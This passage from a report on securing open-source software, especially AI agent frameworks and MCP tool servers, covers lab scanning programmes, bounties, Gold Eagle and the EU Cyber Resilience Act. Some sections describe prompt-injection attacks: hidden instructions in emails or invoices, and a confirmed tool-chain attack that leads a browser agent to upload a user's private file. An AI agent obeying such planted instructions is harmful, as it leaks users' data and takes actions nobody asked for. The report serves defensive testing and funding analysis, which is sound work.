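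At first, the main problem was that so many reports were wrong. Robinson thinks this changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organizations access to much stronger models and maintainers began to receive large numbers of real flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of reports and enquiries OpenSSL's security team received rose from around nine a month to roughly 70. If each took 30 to 60 minutes to read, as the ImageMagick maintainer said, the team would spend 35 to 70 hours a month reading them.

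Better models don't prevent duplicate reports, and may cause more of them. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Ten researchers who search separately with one model may find few more flaws than one researcher would, but they send up to ten times as many reports.

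Maintainers disagree about which step is hardest. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, says the difficulty is now fixing flaws, which depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. Ulises Gascón of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, thinks fixing a flaw is rarely as hard as deciding whether a report is valid and concerns something the project promises to protect. Gascón's view may fit agent software better, since OpenClaw's maintainers closed more than half of the reports they received as invalid, often because the reporter had described something the agent was supposed to do.

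### Is agent software among the projects?

The public CVE records from Anthropic's searches name about 40 projects, including the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database, the LibreOffice suite and OpenSSL. None is an agent framework or a tool server. The remaining projects, well over 600, could include some agent software, but Anthropic normally keeps a project's name private until the period for fixing the flaw has ended.

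Agent users still get some benefit. One CVE describes a flaw in runc, a program that runs software containers, that could let a malicious container image write files to the computer outside the container. Someone who runs an agent in a container to limit the damage from a hostile email depends on programs like runc to keep the agent inside.

Judging by the records, the same models can probably find many of the ordinary flaws in agents' tool servers, if someone asks them to look. Most of the flaws in the records involve programs misusing memory, which is less common in languages like Python and JavaScript. But the models also found a way to become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. In Mastodon, a social network program, they got around the protection that stops a server from contacting internal addresses, the same kind of weakness Padilla tested for in public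 tool servers.

### What the AI labs offer

Anthropic launched its free OSS Scanner in October 2026 as part of a wider security programme. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its earlier work with partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not reduced the risk enough.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the scanning programme's terms. Maintainers who join get an initial scan and periodic scans after that. Reports explain each suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and include a suggested fix when the scanner has one. They go straight to maintainers without human review. Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for publishing these unreviewed flaws, though one may begin if it later confirms a flaw through its ordinary process. Projects can pause the reports or leave the programme.

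Penetration testers assessed 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic says that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other flaws, and one was invalid. The skill scanners on ClawHub did far worse, although they look for a different kind of danger. The test did not cover findings with lower ratings or flaws the scanner missed.

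The scanner could do worse on agent software than on other software. Anthropic warns that reports may overstate a flaw's severity or misunderstand what a project assumes about its users. Those assumptions matter more than usual for agents, because agents are supposed to run commands. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile, so a project with a written policy like OpenClaw's should get better reports than one without.

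Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a fund in August of $35 million in credits for free use of its models. It says earlier direct donations to open-source security organizations came to $4 million, so the company has offered almost nine times as much in credits as in cash. Credits can help a maintainer search code or draft a patch, but they can't replace a salary. At the OpenSSL rate, the $4 million would buy 10,000 hours of expert time, or about two hours for each of the 5,087 reports. That would be enough to read them all but not to fix many of the flaws.

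The credits will go to organizations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or try designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Such designs could suit agents well. For example, the credits could pay for mail servers that can't send anything while an agent reads messages from strangers.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on checking findings before maintainers see them. In June 2026 it launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, whose engineers use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI promises that engineers will review the findings first and help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits says selected projects get a full week of an engineer's time. At the OpenSSL rate, that week would cost almost $16,000, more than a project receives from GitHub's security fund.

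OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a summary of its security programmes, lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open source. By August 2026 the work covered 41 projects and had produced 858 findings and 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches, compared with the 37 that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June. The first projects included curl, Python, Go and urllib3, but none of those named was an agent framework or a tool server.

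Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, since long before these programmes began. It also gave part of the $12.5 million that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage.

### Who qualifies

Anthropic intends its scanner for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to look into more. It considers each application separately and favours established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. This avoids sending volunteers more reports than they can handle, but the projects with the least help are also the least likely to qualify. The sole author of a mail server for agents, for example, could be turned down because the project is new and nobody else is there to read the reports.

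The credit fund has a similar problem because Anthropic is starting with a small number of large grants to organizations that support maintainers. A single maintainer would have to get help through one of them. A few large grants cost less to run than thousands of small ones, and Anthropic may learn more from them about what works. The fund could help tool server developers if an organization such as the Agentic AI Foundation applied on their behalf.

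OpenAI made its largest promise in September 2026, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models, training and technical help, with the aim that recipients use it within six months. The announcement lists open-source maintainers after water and electricity companies, governments, banks and non-profits. Applying guarantees neither eligibility nor funding, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* notes that the rules for independent projects are still undefined. The $1 billion is the most that all these groups could receive together, and it is not yet known how much will reach agent software.

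### Free help from companies that sell the tools

The best argument for this help is that the flaws exist whether or not a lab looks for them, and attackers can increasingly find them with similar models. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* adds that advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organizations with large budgets and dedicated teams, and that maintainers will adopt them widely only if they are free.

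Some recipients think the reports are very good. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that early AI reports were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, found that scans of two of its projects with Anthropic's models were specific and detailed enough to be useful. A donation from Anthropic then helped it start scanning across the whole foundation, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

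Maintainers could also have much less checking to do if a model can write a working exploit and show that a patch stops it. This works best when the exploit gives the same result every time. A hidden instruction in an email may succeed with one model and fail with another, so a maintainer can't check a fix for it by running the attack once.

But the labs have a commercial interest in the work they sponsor. Anthropic announced the $35 million fund alongside an upgrade to Claude Security, which searches companies' code for flaws, and Anthropic charges those companies for using the model. Every well-known project that accepts free scans helps advertise the paid service. Credits also bring recipients to the lab's own models, and a foundation that builds its checking process around those models may have to pay for them when the credits run out.

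Snyk's free scanner serves a similar purpose for Snyk, but the labs' arrangement has a clear advantage for the public because Anthropic sends its reports to the maintainer instead of only warning its own customers. Once the maintainer publishes a fix, everyone who updates is safer, including people who use another company's model.

A lab's choice of targets is harder to defend. The lab decides which projects are important enough to search, and a flaw in Linux or OpenSSL brings it more attention than one in an invoicing server with a few hundred users. The choice may still be right, since far more people use Linux. But a lab could cheaply reduce the imbalance by scanning the most installed tool servers and paying someone to handle the reports. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the safety of MCP because it created the protocol.

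### What a bug bounty rewards

A bug bounty pays for finding a flaw, but not for reading the report or writing the fix. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how a contributor gets credit for a report or fix, perhaps with a CVE number, while the maintainer gets more work.

Cheap AI makes the imbalance much worse. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 2% chance of being valid, so it earns $20 on average. If a report takes a day to write, hardly anyone will bother. If an agent can write one for $1, a person can send 100 reports for $100 and expect to earn $2,000. The project then has to read 98 invalid reports, which takes more than two weeks of work at an hour each.

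A refundable deposit could discourage this. If each report required a $30 deposit, forfeited if the report was invalid, sending the same 100 reports would lose the sender about $1,000 overall. But a deposit would also put off honest researchers who aren't sure they are right or can't afford it.

The curl project permanently ended its bounty for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-generated reports, some of which took hours to check. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, hoped this would give people less reason to send such reports, and believed the best researchers would still report flaws for free. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how curl also left HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and asked for reports through GitHub or email. A month later, curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

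Curl's maintainers were still short of time after removing the bounty, and the project later announced that it would accept no reports during July except emergencies from paying customers. According to Poireault, Stenberg had by then come to value AI for finding flaws. Curl was also among the first projects in Patch the Planet, through which engineers whose time OpenAI supports now bring it patches.

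Bounties are still useful when a project has money and people to read the reports. They reach specialists no sponsor would think to hire, and the project pays only for results. Companies set up the Internet Bug Bounty (a pooled fund) and huntr (which focuses on AI software) to reward researchers for finding flaws in projects that couldn't pay them. A fund like that can draw researchers to a small agent project, but it can also draw careless reports unless the fund pays for triage too.

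Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to move to private research and invitation-only bounties. Invitations keep out most careless reports, but a project has to know good researchers before it can invite them. OpenClaw could probably find some through its security work, but a new tool server's developers would have a much harder time.

### Paying people to check and repair

Alpha-Omega pays for Security Engineers in Residence, who work inside open-source communities to confirm reported flaws, help write fixes and respond to emergencies. Each community's own organization contracts its engineers with a grant from Alpha-Omega. The programme began in May 2026 with a six-month term, which Alpha-Omega has renewed for another six months. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 engineers in 11 communities, including Linux, FreeBSD, Rust and Node.js.

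Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, roughly 11 per engineer per week. It extrapolated that total from surveys that each covered two weeks, and it counts a report that an engineer quickly dismissed the same as a flaw that took days to fix.

The Drupal project, which makes software for building websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. AI had found more flaws, and volunteers alone would have struggled to handle so many. OSTIF has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues. In Erlang and Elixir, two related programming languages, the number of CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August, and the foundation behind Erlang says the work needs sustained funding.

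Some preventive work takes engineers little time. Jacob Finkelman, who works with the Rust programming language, advises projects to write one sentence on what their software is and isn't for. This helps both AI scanners and people decide whether a report matters. OpenClaw's longer security policy serves the same purpose, but a tool server's developer could write the one-sentence version in a few minutes.

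No agent framework or tool server community is on Alpha-Omega's list. The engineers who support Node.js, which runs OpenClaw, help agent users indirectly. An engineer for the MCP development kits or the most popular tool servers would help them more. The role would suit software that changes every week, because a resident engineer can examine each new version. But with six-month contracts, the engineers and the projects can't be sure the money will continue, which is the same problem OpenSSL's developers had with yearly grants.

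### Ninety-nine checked reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have tested a way to reduce maintainers' share of the work. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Two of the projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP (a library for building tool servers), are agent software. The others were Caddy, Express, ImageMagick and Netty. All six had taken part in GitHub's security fund.

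A Microsoft model did the first search. GitHub's security staff then removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked that the remaining flaws were real and worked out how to fix them. They spent about two days per project on manual checks. If that means two working days for one person, the checking took about an hour per report and would have cost roughly $6,400 per project at the OpenSSL rate. A sponsor could easily afford that, though the figure excludes the cost of the model and of removing duplicates.

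By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release. The pilot seems to have done better than the larger programmes:

| Programme | Projects | Reports or findings | Repairs | Checks before maintainers saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November | 680 | 5,087 reports | 629 patched (12%) | Outside firms, for 1,862 |
| OpenAI, to August | 41 | 858 findings | 143 patches accepted (17%) | Trail of Bits and other engineers |
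| GitHub and Microsoft, to 15 November | 6 | 99 reports | 55 fixed (56%) | Seven Microsoft researchers |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's total counts findings that its partners still had to validate, and one patch can fix more than one flaw. GitHub and Microsoft worked with maintainers who had already taken a security course, and the six teams had relatively few reports to handle. Anthropic sent its reports to over a hundred times as many projects, some of which may have had no active maintainer.

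Even so, the pilot supports what maintainers have been saying. The ImageMagick maintainer found that reports with confirmed flaws and suggested fixes saved a lot of time. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had been released, however, and better reports can't remove that delay because maintainers still have to test the changes together and publish a new version.

The totals don't show how many of the flaws were in AutoGPT or FastMCP. But a fix in FastMCP could protect many tool servers if their developers update the library, so a sponsor's money is better spent on libraries like FastMCP than on most individual servers. Microsoft announced a newer version of its security model alongside the results, so the pilot also served as advertising.

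### Athena, Akrites and Lightwell

Large companies have set up groups to deal with the same problem. Poireault counts at least five that started within about two months in 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May, the security company Chainguard followed with Athena in June, and the Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of that month. In July the US government announced its own clearinghouse for vulnerability reports.

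The groups aim to help different users. Lightwell, which has $5 billion in announced backing, is meant to protect Red Hat's business customers from flaws in the open-source versions they run today. Other users benefit only if the fixes also reach the original projects, as with the patches Aikido sells.

Chainguard saw demand from banks, which its security chief, Quincy Castro, said had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. A bank that finds a flaw in a free library can patch its own copy, but writing a fix that suits every user and persuading the maintainers to accept it takes more work and, as with a shared audit, mostly benefits others.

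Athena's best-known result so far comes from a six-hour run with one of Anthropic's Mythos models. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that the run led to more than a dozen confirmed flaws in a single open-source project, most of which would have let an attacker run code without logging in. Finding these flaws doesn't make the project's users safer until its maintainers release fixes.

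Akrites is meant to coordinate repairs, and both Anthropic and OpenAI support it. A shared group could spare maintainers a lot of work by combining duplicate reports of a flaw before sending them on, which is the service Torvalds would need most. But it would have to persuade rival companies to share unfixed flaws, and a leak of those flaws could be very damaging.

In the $127,000 OpenSSL audit, a sponsor paid for defined work and got a report, unlike in any of these launches. Lightwell's $5 billion and OpenAI's $1 billion are commitments, while Drupal's 256 advisories and the pilot's 55 fixes are finished work. OpenSSF's plan after Log4Shell also began with a large announcement, but did not deliver all it promised. The AI labs have moved faster than the companies did then, partly because they can give away access to their own models without asking anyone else for money.

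### Servers with nobody left to fix them

All these programmes depend on a maintainer who is willing to accept a patch, and some tool servers no longer have one. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes coding agents that install abandoned servers because those servers appeared in the models' training data. Some have serious flaws that nobody is fixing. A model may recommend a server years after its author stopped working on it, and a user who trusts the recommendation may never look at the project's page.

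A better report would make no difference when a server has no maintainer. A sponsor could pay someone to take over the server, but unless the new maintainer got control of the original package, agents would keep installing it. It would usually be cheaper for the registry to block the package, or for the coding agent to check whether a server still has a maintainer before installing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both make coding agents, so they could add that check without finding any new flaws.

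## What do governments fund, and what does the law require?

Governments can pay for security testing or make companies legally responsible for it. Germany and the United States have spent tens of millions on open-source security, though not on agents in particular. The European Union has passed a law that makes companies responsible for the open-source components in products they sell.

### Public money

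Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which helped fund curl and PyPI, began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. In its first two years it committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly €380,000 each. That is far more than an audit costs, because most of the money pays developers to maintain the software. A separate programme offers projects bug bounties and audits, with OSTIF organizing the audits.

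The agency supports basic technologies that other software depends on and doesn't fund applications for end users. The official MCP development kits might qualify, since many tool servers are built with them. OpenClaw probably wouldn't, because it is an application. The developer of a single tool server would have a better chance with NGI Zero, a group of EU-financed funds run by the Dutch foundation NLnet. It has given small projects first grants of €5,000 to €50,000 and can arrange a security review.

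DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The prizes came to $29.5 million, more than twenty times what Alpha-Omega spent on audits in 2025. In the final round in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The average task cost about $152.

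The finalists had to release their systems as open source, so any maintainer can use them. But the final round tested programs in C and Java, while most tool servers are in Python or JavaScript, so someone would have to adapt the systems first. The systems also look for flaws in code, and the hidden instruction in the supplier's email works without one.

After the contest, OSTIF took on the work of confirming the real flaws and reporting them to maintainers. Woeste lists this work among the results OSTIF published with Alpha-Omega in spring 2026, and says OSTIF is still using the teams' systems to find, verify and disclose flaws. She gives no budget for this work.

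### Gold Eagle

In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a national clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

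Gold Eagle is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm reported flaws, remove duplicate reports, and get the most urgent patches to those who need them. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that AI would analyse and rank the reports, and that the most important would then go to its CERT Coordination Center, whose staff work with developers on fixes (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

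The government has not announced a budget. The order depends on money that Congress has already approved, and the White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as using "existing authorities and resources". The order also told the budget office to look for grant programmes that could support people developing AI tools to detect flaws. It gave no such instruction about grants for fixing flaws, although maintainers are much shorter of help with fixing flaws than with finding them.

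The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. By mid-August the government had still explained little about how it would work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she advised measuring repair rates and times before and after the launch, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

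Companies may also be reluctant to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over the flaws it submits. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, a former government security chief made a similar point and called for legal protection for companies that report voluntarily. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw does not by itself increase the reporter's liability.

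Some critics think the government should instead have rebuilt CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Others see a use for Gold Eagle alongside the industry groups. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, doesn't expect people to report flaws to it first, but thinks it could handle those that need national coordination.

A flaw in an MCP development kit could be one of those, because thousands of servers might need the fix at once and their authors have no common employer. A flaw in one person's calendar server would still go to that person. Gold Eagle can also do little about prompt injection, which no patch can fully fix. The executive order mentions AI agents once, in a passage about criminals who use them to steal data.

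### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of companies

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. The Act calls such a company a manufacturer, even if it makes only software. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, taking into account how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and keep the assessment up to date. It must also test the product's security regularly and deal with flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years.

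These duties cover the whole product, including any free components. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care, so that components from other people don't make the product unsafe. The Act's introductory text lists four ways to do this:

- check whether the component carries the CE marking, by which its own manufacturer declares that it meets EU rules
- check whether it gets regular security updates
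- look it up in public databases of known flaws
- carry out additional security tests

A manufacturer may need only one of these, depending on the risk. The database search is the cheapest, but it is weak evidence that agent software is secure. As the Ada Logics review suggested, a project may have a clean record only because nobody has looked for flaws. The CE marking can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because manufacturers may assess most ordinary products themselves.

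A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code, which could reduce the waste from private forks. Regulators can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but they must take the company's size into account.

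### Volunteers, foundations and registries

A volunteer who publishes a tool server without making money from it has no duties under the Act. Financial help from a company that uses the server doesn't change this, and neither do donations, unless the volunteer means to make a profit from them. People who contribute code to someone else's project are also exempt.

Selling technical support for more than it costs to provide can count as commercial activity under the Act. An author who does this may become a manufacturer, with the same duties and maximum fines as any other manufacturer. The only concession on fines for small companies covers missing the first deadline for reporting an attack. The Act could therefore discourage some authors from selling support, one of the few ways they can earn money from free software.

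The European Union defines "open-source software stewards" as organizations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. The OpenClaw Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation both seem to qualify. A steward must have a written policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report some attacks, depending on its part in developing the software. The European Union does not require stewards to pay for tests, and exempts them from fines.

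LangChain's developer is harder to classify as a manufacturer or a steward. It gives away a library and sells a monitoring service. The Act treats free software as commercial when a company uses it to make money from other services, but a company that doesn't make money from the free software can be a steward. A manufacturer has to test the library and can be fined, while a steward needs only a policy.

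Registries such as ClawHub have few duties under the Act, since hosting free software does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. The Act also does little about companies that install an agent for their own staff, because they aren't selling it. It covers a manufacturer's own online service if the product needs that service to work, but not a service that someone else designed and runs. Cloud services in general come under a different EU law, so a company could avoid many of the Act's duties by offering the same agent only as a website.

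### When the duties begin

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. The rule covers products already on the market, and a company that sells an agent must report an attack on a free tool server inside it. The rule does not require anyone to look for flaws that attackers haven't used yet.

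Under the Act as adopted, the duties to assess, test and maintain products apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial change, such as adding a function that makes an attack more likely. Letting an email assistant make payments would probably count. Agent products often gain new tools, so many older ones may lose their exemption quickly.

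The Act's wording suggests that the September rules do not cover stewards. Only the article on manufacturers' reporting took effect then, and the stewards' duties are in a separate article that applies from December 2027. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) described the September rules as covering stewards too.

### One product, a framework and three tool servers

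Suppose a company sells an office assistant that runs on customers' computers. It reads email, arranges meetings and prepares invoices. The company built it from a free agent framework and three free tool servers:

| Component | Who maintains it | That maintainer's duties | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A non-profit foundation | Those of a steward | Updates, known flaws, its own tests |
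| Mail server | A company that sells support for it at a profit | Those of a manufacturer | CE marking, updates, known flaws, its own tests |
| Calendar server | One unpaid author | None | Updates, known flaws, its own tests |
| Invoice server | Nobody since last year | None | Known flaws, its own tests |

The company has the strongest reason to pay for an adversarial test of the complete assistant. Its risk assessment must cover foreseeable uses, and anyone who sells a program that reads email can foresee that strangers will send it hostile messages. The framework's developers couldn't run this test because they don't know which model, permissions and servers the company will choose. A tester would plant instructions in emails, invitations and invoices, then check whether the assistant leaked anything or took an action the customer hadn't asked for. When the company changes the model or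 adds a server, it has to update its risk assessment, which may require another test.

It also has good reason to pay someone to review parts of the code. The framework's permission checks matter most, followed by the calendar and invoice servers, since neither server has a manufacturer responsible for it. Scanning dependencies for known flaws would be cheap enough to do on every release.

A week of adversarial testing and a week of reading code would cost about $32,000 at the rate Trail of Bits charged for the OpenSSL audit. If the company sells 4,000 copies, that is $8 a copy. The customers who benefit would pay for the testing, and no sponsor would have to choose the project or raise the money.

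The calendar server's author gets none of that $32,000. If the tester finds a flaw, the company must report it to the author and share any fix it has written. That could be very useful to an author who has never had an audit. But the company doesn't have to help review the fix or release a new version, or tell anyone if the tester finds nothing. If 100 companies use the server and all find the same flaw, the author could get 100 reports about it. Linus Torvalds already has this problem with duplicate reports about Linux.

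The invoice server has no author to receive a report, so the company would have to fix it alone, possibly for five years. Replacing the server before launch would be sensible. The calendar server's author might also stop work during those five years, leaving the company with the same problem. Paying the author a modest yearly fee may be cheaper than taking over the code later. The Act doesn't require companies to pay authors, but it gives them a selfish reason to do so.

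### Does liability put the cost in the right place?

The argument for laws like this is that the company selling a product, unlike an unpaid author, earns money from it, knows how it has put the parts together, and can spread the cost of testing over its customers. Ross Anderson's comparison of banks supports this argument, since there was less fraud where the banks bore the burden of proof.

Moussouris thinks governments should consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws, fund the maintainers who fix them, and require companies to spend a percentage of their profits from closed software on the open-source libraries they use. In her view, "Voluntary investment is clearly not sufficient." Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the last two proposals would get money to maintainers.

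The EU also has a new product liability directive, which the Act describes as complementary. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from unsafe products even when they were not at fault, and a product can count as unsafe if its manufacturer fails to supply security updates. But the directive compensates only individuals, so if the office assistant forwarded a supplier's prices and bank details to a criminal, the supplier would have to rely on other laws to recover its loss.

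One objection is that companies will test in private. The Act requires a manufacturer to keep its risk assessment and give it to the authorities on request, but not to publish it, so companies that sell products built on the same framework could still duplicate each other's reviews.

Companies may also try to pass the work on to volunteers. Emailing a maintainer a questionnaire about security practices takes a company almost no effort. If 300 companies each sent one maintainer a form that took two hours, answering them all would take 600 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work. Maintainers who earn nothing from the software can refuse, because the Act doesn't require them to answer. But they may lose users if they refuse, and some will probably fill in the forms anyway.

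Finally, some companies will drop small projects rather than test them. A legal department may prefer a mail server with a CE marking to a better one by an unpaid author. Dropping the small project could make the company's product safer if the project was neglected. It could also deprive the project of users who would have reported flaws or helped with the code, leaving fewer people to examine the server for its remaining users.

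### One test for many sellers

Article 25 of the Act could remedy the duplication. It allows the European Commission to create voluntary attestation programmes for assessing free software against some or all of the Act's requirements. The software's developers, companies that use it, or public authorities could pay for an attestation, and a company could rely on the result as part of its due diligence. For example, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency or a group of manufacturers could pay for an attestation of the MCP development kits, and every seller could use it.

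Sharing an attestation could save companies a lot of money. At the prices in the earlier invented example, 100 companies that each bought a $1,500 private review of the same server would spend $150,000 in total. If they split the cost of one attestation at the audit's price of $40,000, each would pay $400 and get a deeper examination.

The law also makes it easier to find companies willing to pay, because they now have to check the server somehow. But companies may still wait for others to pay, since a company that paid nothing could also rely on a published attestation. The Commission could let only the companies that paid use the attestation as proof of due diligence, but that would weaken the case for spending public money on it.

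The Act sets no deadline for creating these programmes and provides no money for them. An attestation would also cover only one version of the software. For an encryption library, that might be enough for a year or more, but tool servers change too often. A useful programme for agent software would have to pay for a quick check of each new release as well as the original examination.

### What buyers can demand

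Under EU law, any buyer, public or private, can set stricter security requirements than the Act does for products it buys for its own purposes. When EU governments buy software, they must also consider how well the manufacturer handles flaws. Moussouris recommends that buyers write liability for security failures into their contracts.

A city that wants an agent to answer residents' emails could ask each bidder for a recent adversarial test of the complete product, with the model, permissions and tool servers the city will use. It could also require the winner to publish the results for any free components, after giving the maintainers time to fix flaws. The winner would probably add the cost to its price, but other users of those components would get the findings for free.

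## Can the testing keep pace with adoption?

Sponsors can't pay experts to audit every new tool server, because developers publish hundreds a day. They could afford to test the few hundred most-installed servers and retest them as the software changes. Most of the money would go to checking and fixing flaws, since AI has made the initial search for them very cheap.

### How fast agent software is growing

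Developers downloaded MCP's official development kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a month a year earlier, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). The total covers the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby kits. Most of the growth came after the spring, when Soria Parra told a conference that downloads had passed 110 million a month, the Agentic AI Foundation reported. Downloads are a poor count of users because an automated build can fetch the same kit many times a day. But use of the protocol has also grown. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

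The official MCP Registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, or about 195 a day, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). By 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140, nearly all from the same registry. If both sources remove duplicates in the same way, the registry has gained more than 500 servers a day since August. A listed server may not work, and both counts miss most servers listed only in other catalogues.

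Skills multiplied even faster for a while. One marketplace grew from 15,082 listings in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later, according to crawls cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026). ClawHub had 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June, but only 68,096 in mid-July. Xiong and Zhang found that the number of new skills created there peaked in March. The catalogue's net growth fell from about 350 skills a day in spring to about 130 in early summer, which is still too many for a small team to read.

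### Three attempts to test tool servers at scale

Zha and colleagues, from universities in the United States and Singapore, have published one of the largest analyses of tool servers' code. They collected 17,972 candidate projects between April and July 2025. After removing dead links, duplicates and projects without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

The SCAN-MCP scanner first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then marks where outside input enters the code and where the code does something dangerous, such as running a command. The model also classifies every ordered pair of tools in a server by whether the first could affect the second. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that lead from outside input to a dangerous action. Finally, the model writes a trial attack for each suspected flaw.

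In one confirmed attack on a server that controls a web browser, the agent opens an attacker's page, clicks the page's file-selection button and uploads a private file from the user's computer. Each tool does only its normal job. The researchers also ran the last tool alone for 19 confirmed attacks that used several tools, and none of the attacks worked that way.

The researchers reproduced 124 of the 150 reports they checked, but didn't check the other 26,973. If the same share of the unchecked reports were real, the servers would contain about 22,400 flaws in total. That estimate is rough, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all the reports about chains but none of the chain reports in the sample. The code dates from 2025, so developers may have since fixed some of the flaws or abandoned the servers.

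Public money from Singapore supported the work through Nanyang Technological University and a national cybersecurity research office. Amazon, Cisco, the electronics company Keysight and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving partly supported the team members at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Padilla, an independent researcher, tested live servers instead of source code. In July 2026 he searched eleven sources, including package registries and records of web certificates, and confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet. His program ran up to 34 kinds of test on 414 of them. For example, it checked a document search server for SQL injection by sending a query containing a condition that is always true. The reply was much larger than usual, which showed that the database had run the condition as a command.

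Padilla manually confirmed 68 flaws and reported them to the maintainers. About 92% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. Some of those used other keys, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the 21 July run, 106 of 464 servers let strangers use their tools without credentials.

Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers (41.6%) had disappeared. Many had probably been temporary experiments, and some may return at another address with the same flaw. Servers with a critical rating were less likely to disappear (9 of 41, or 22%). Some maintainers fixed their flaws within a day, while others didn't reply for weeks.

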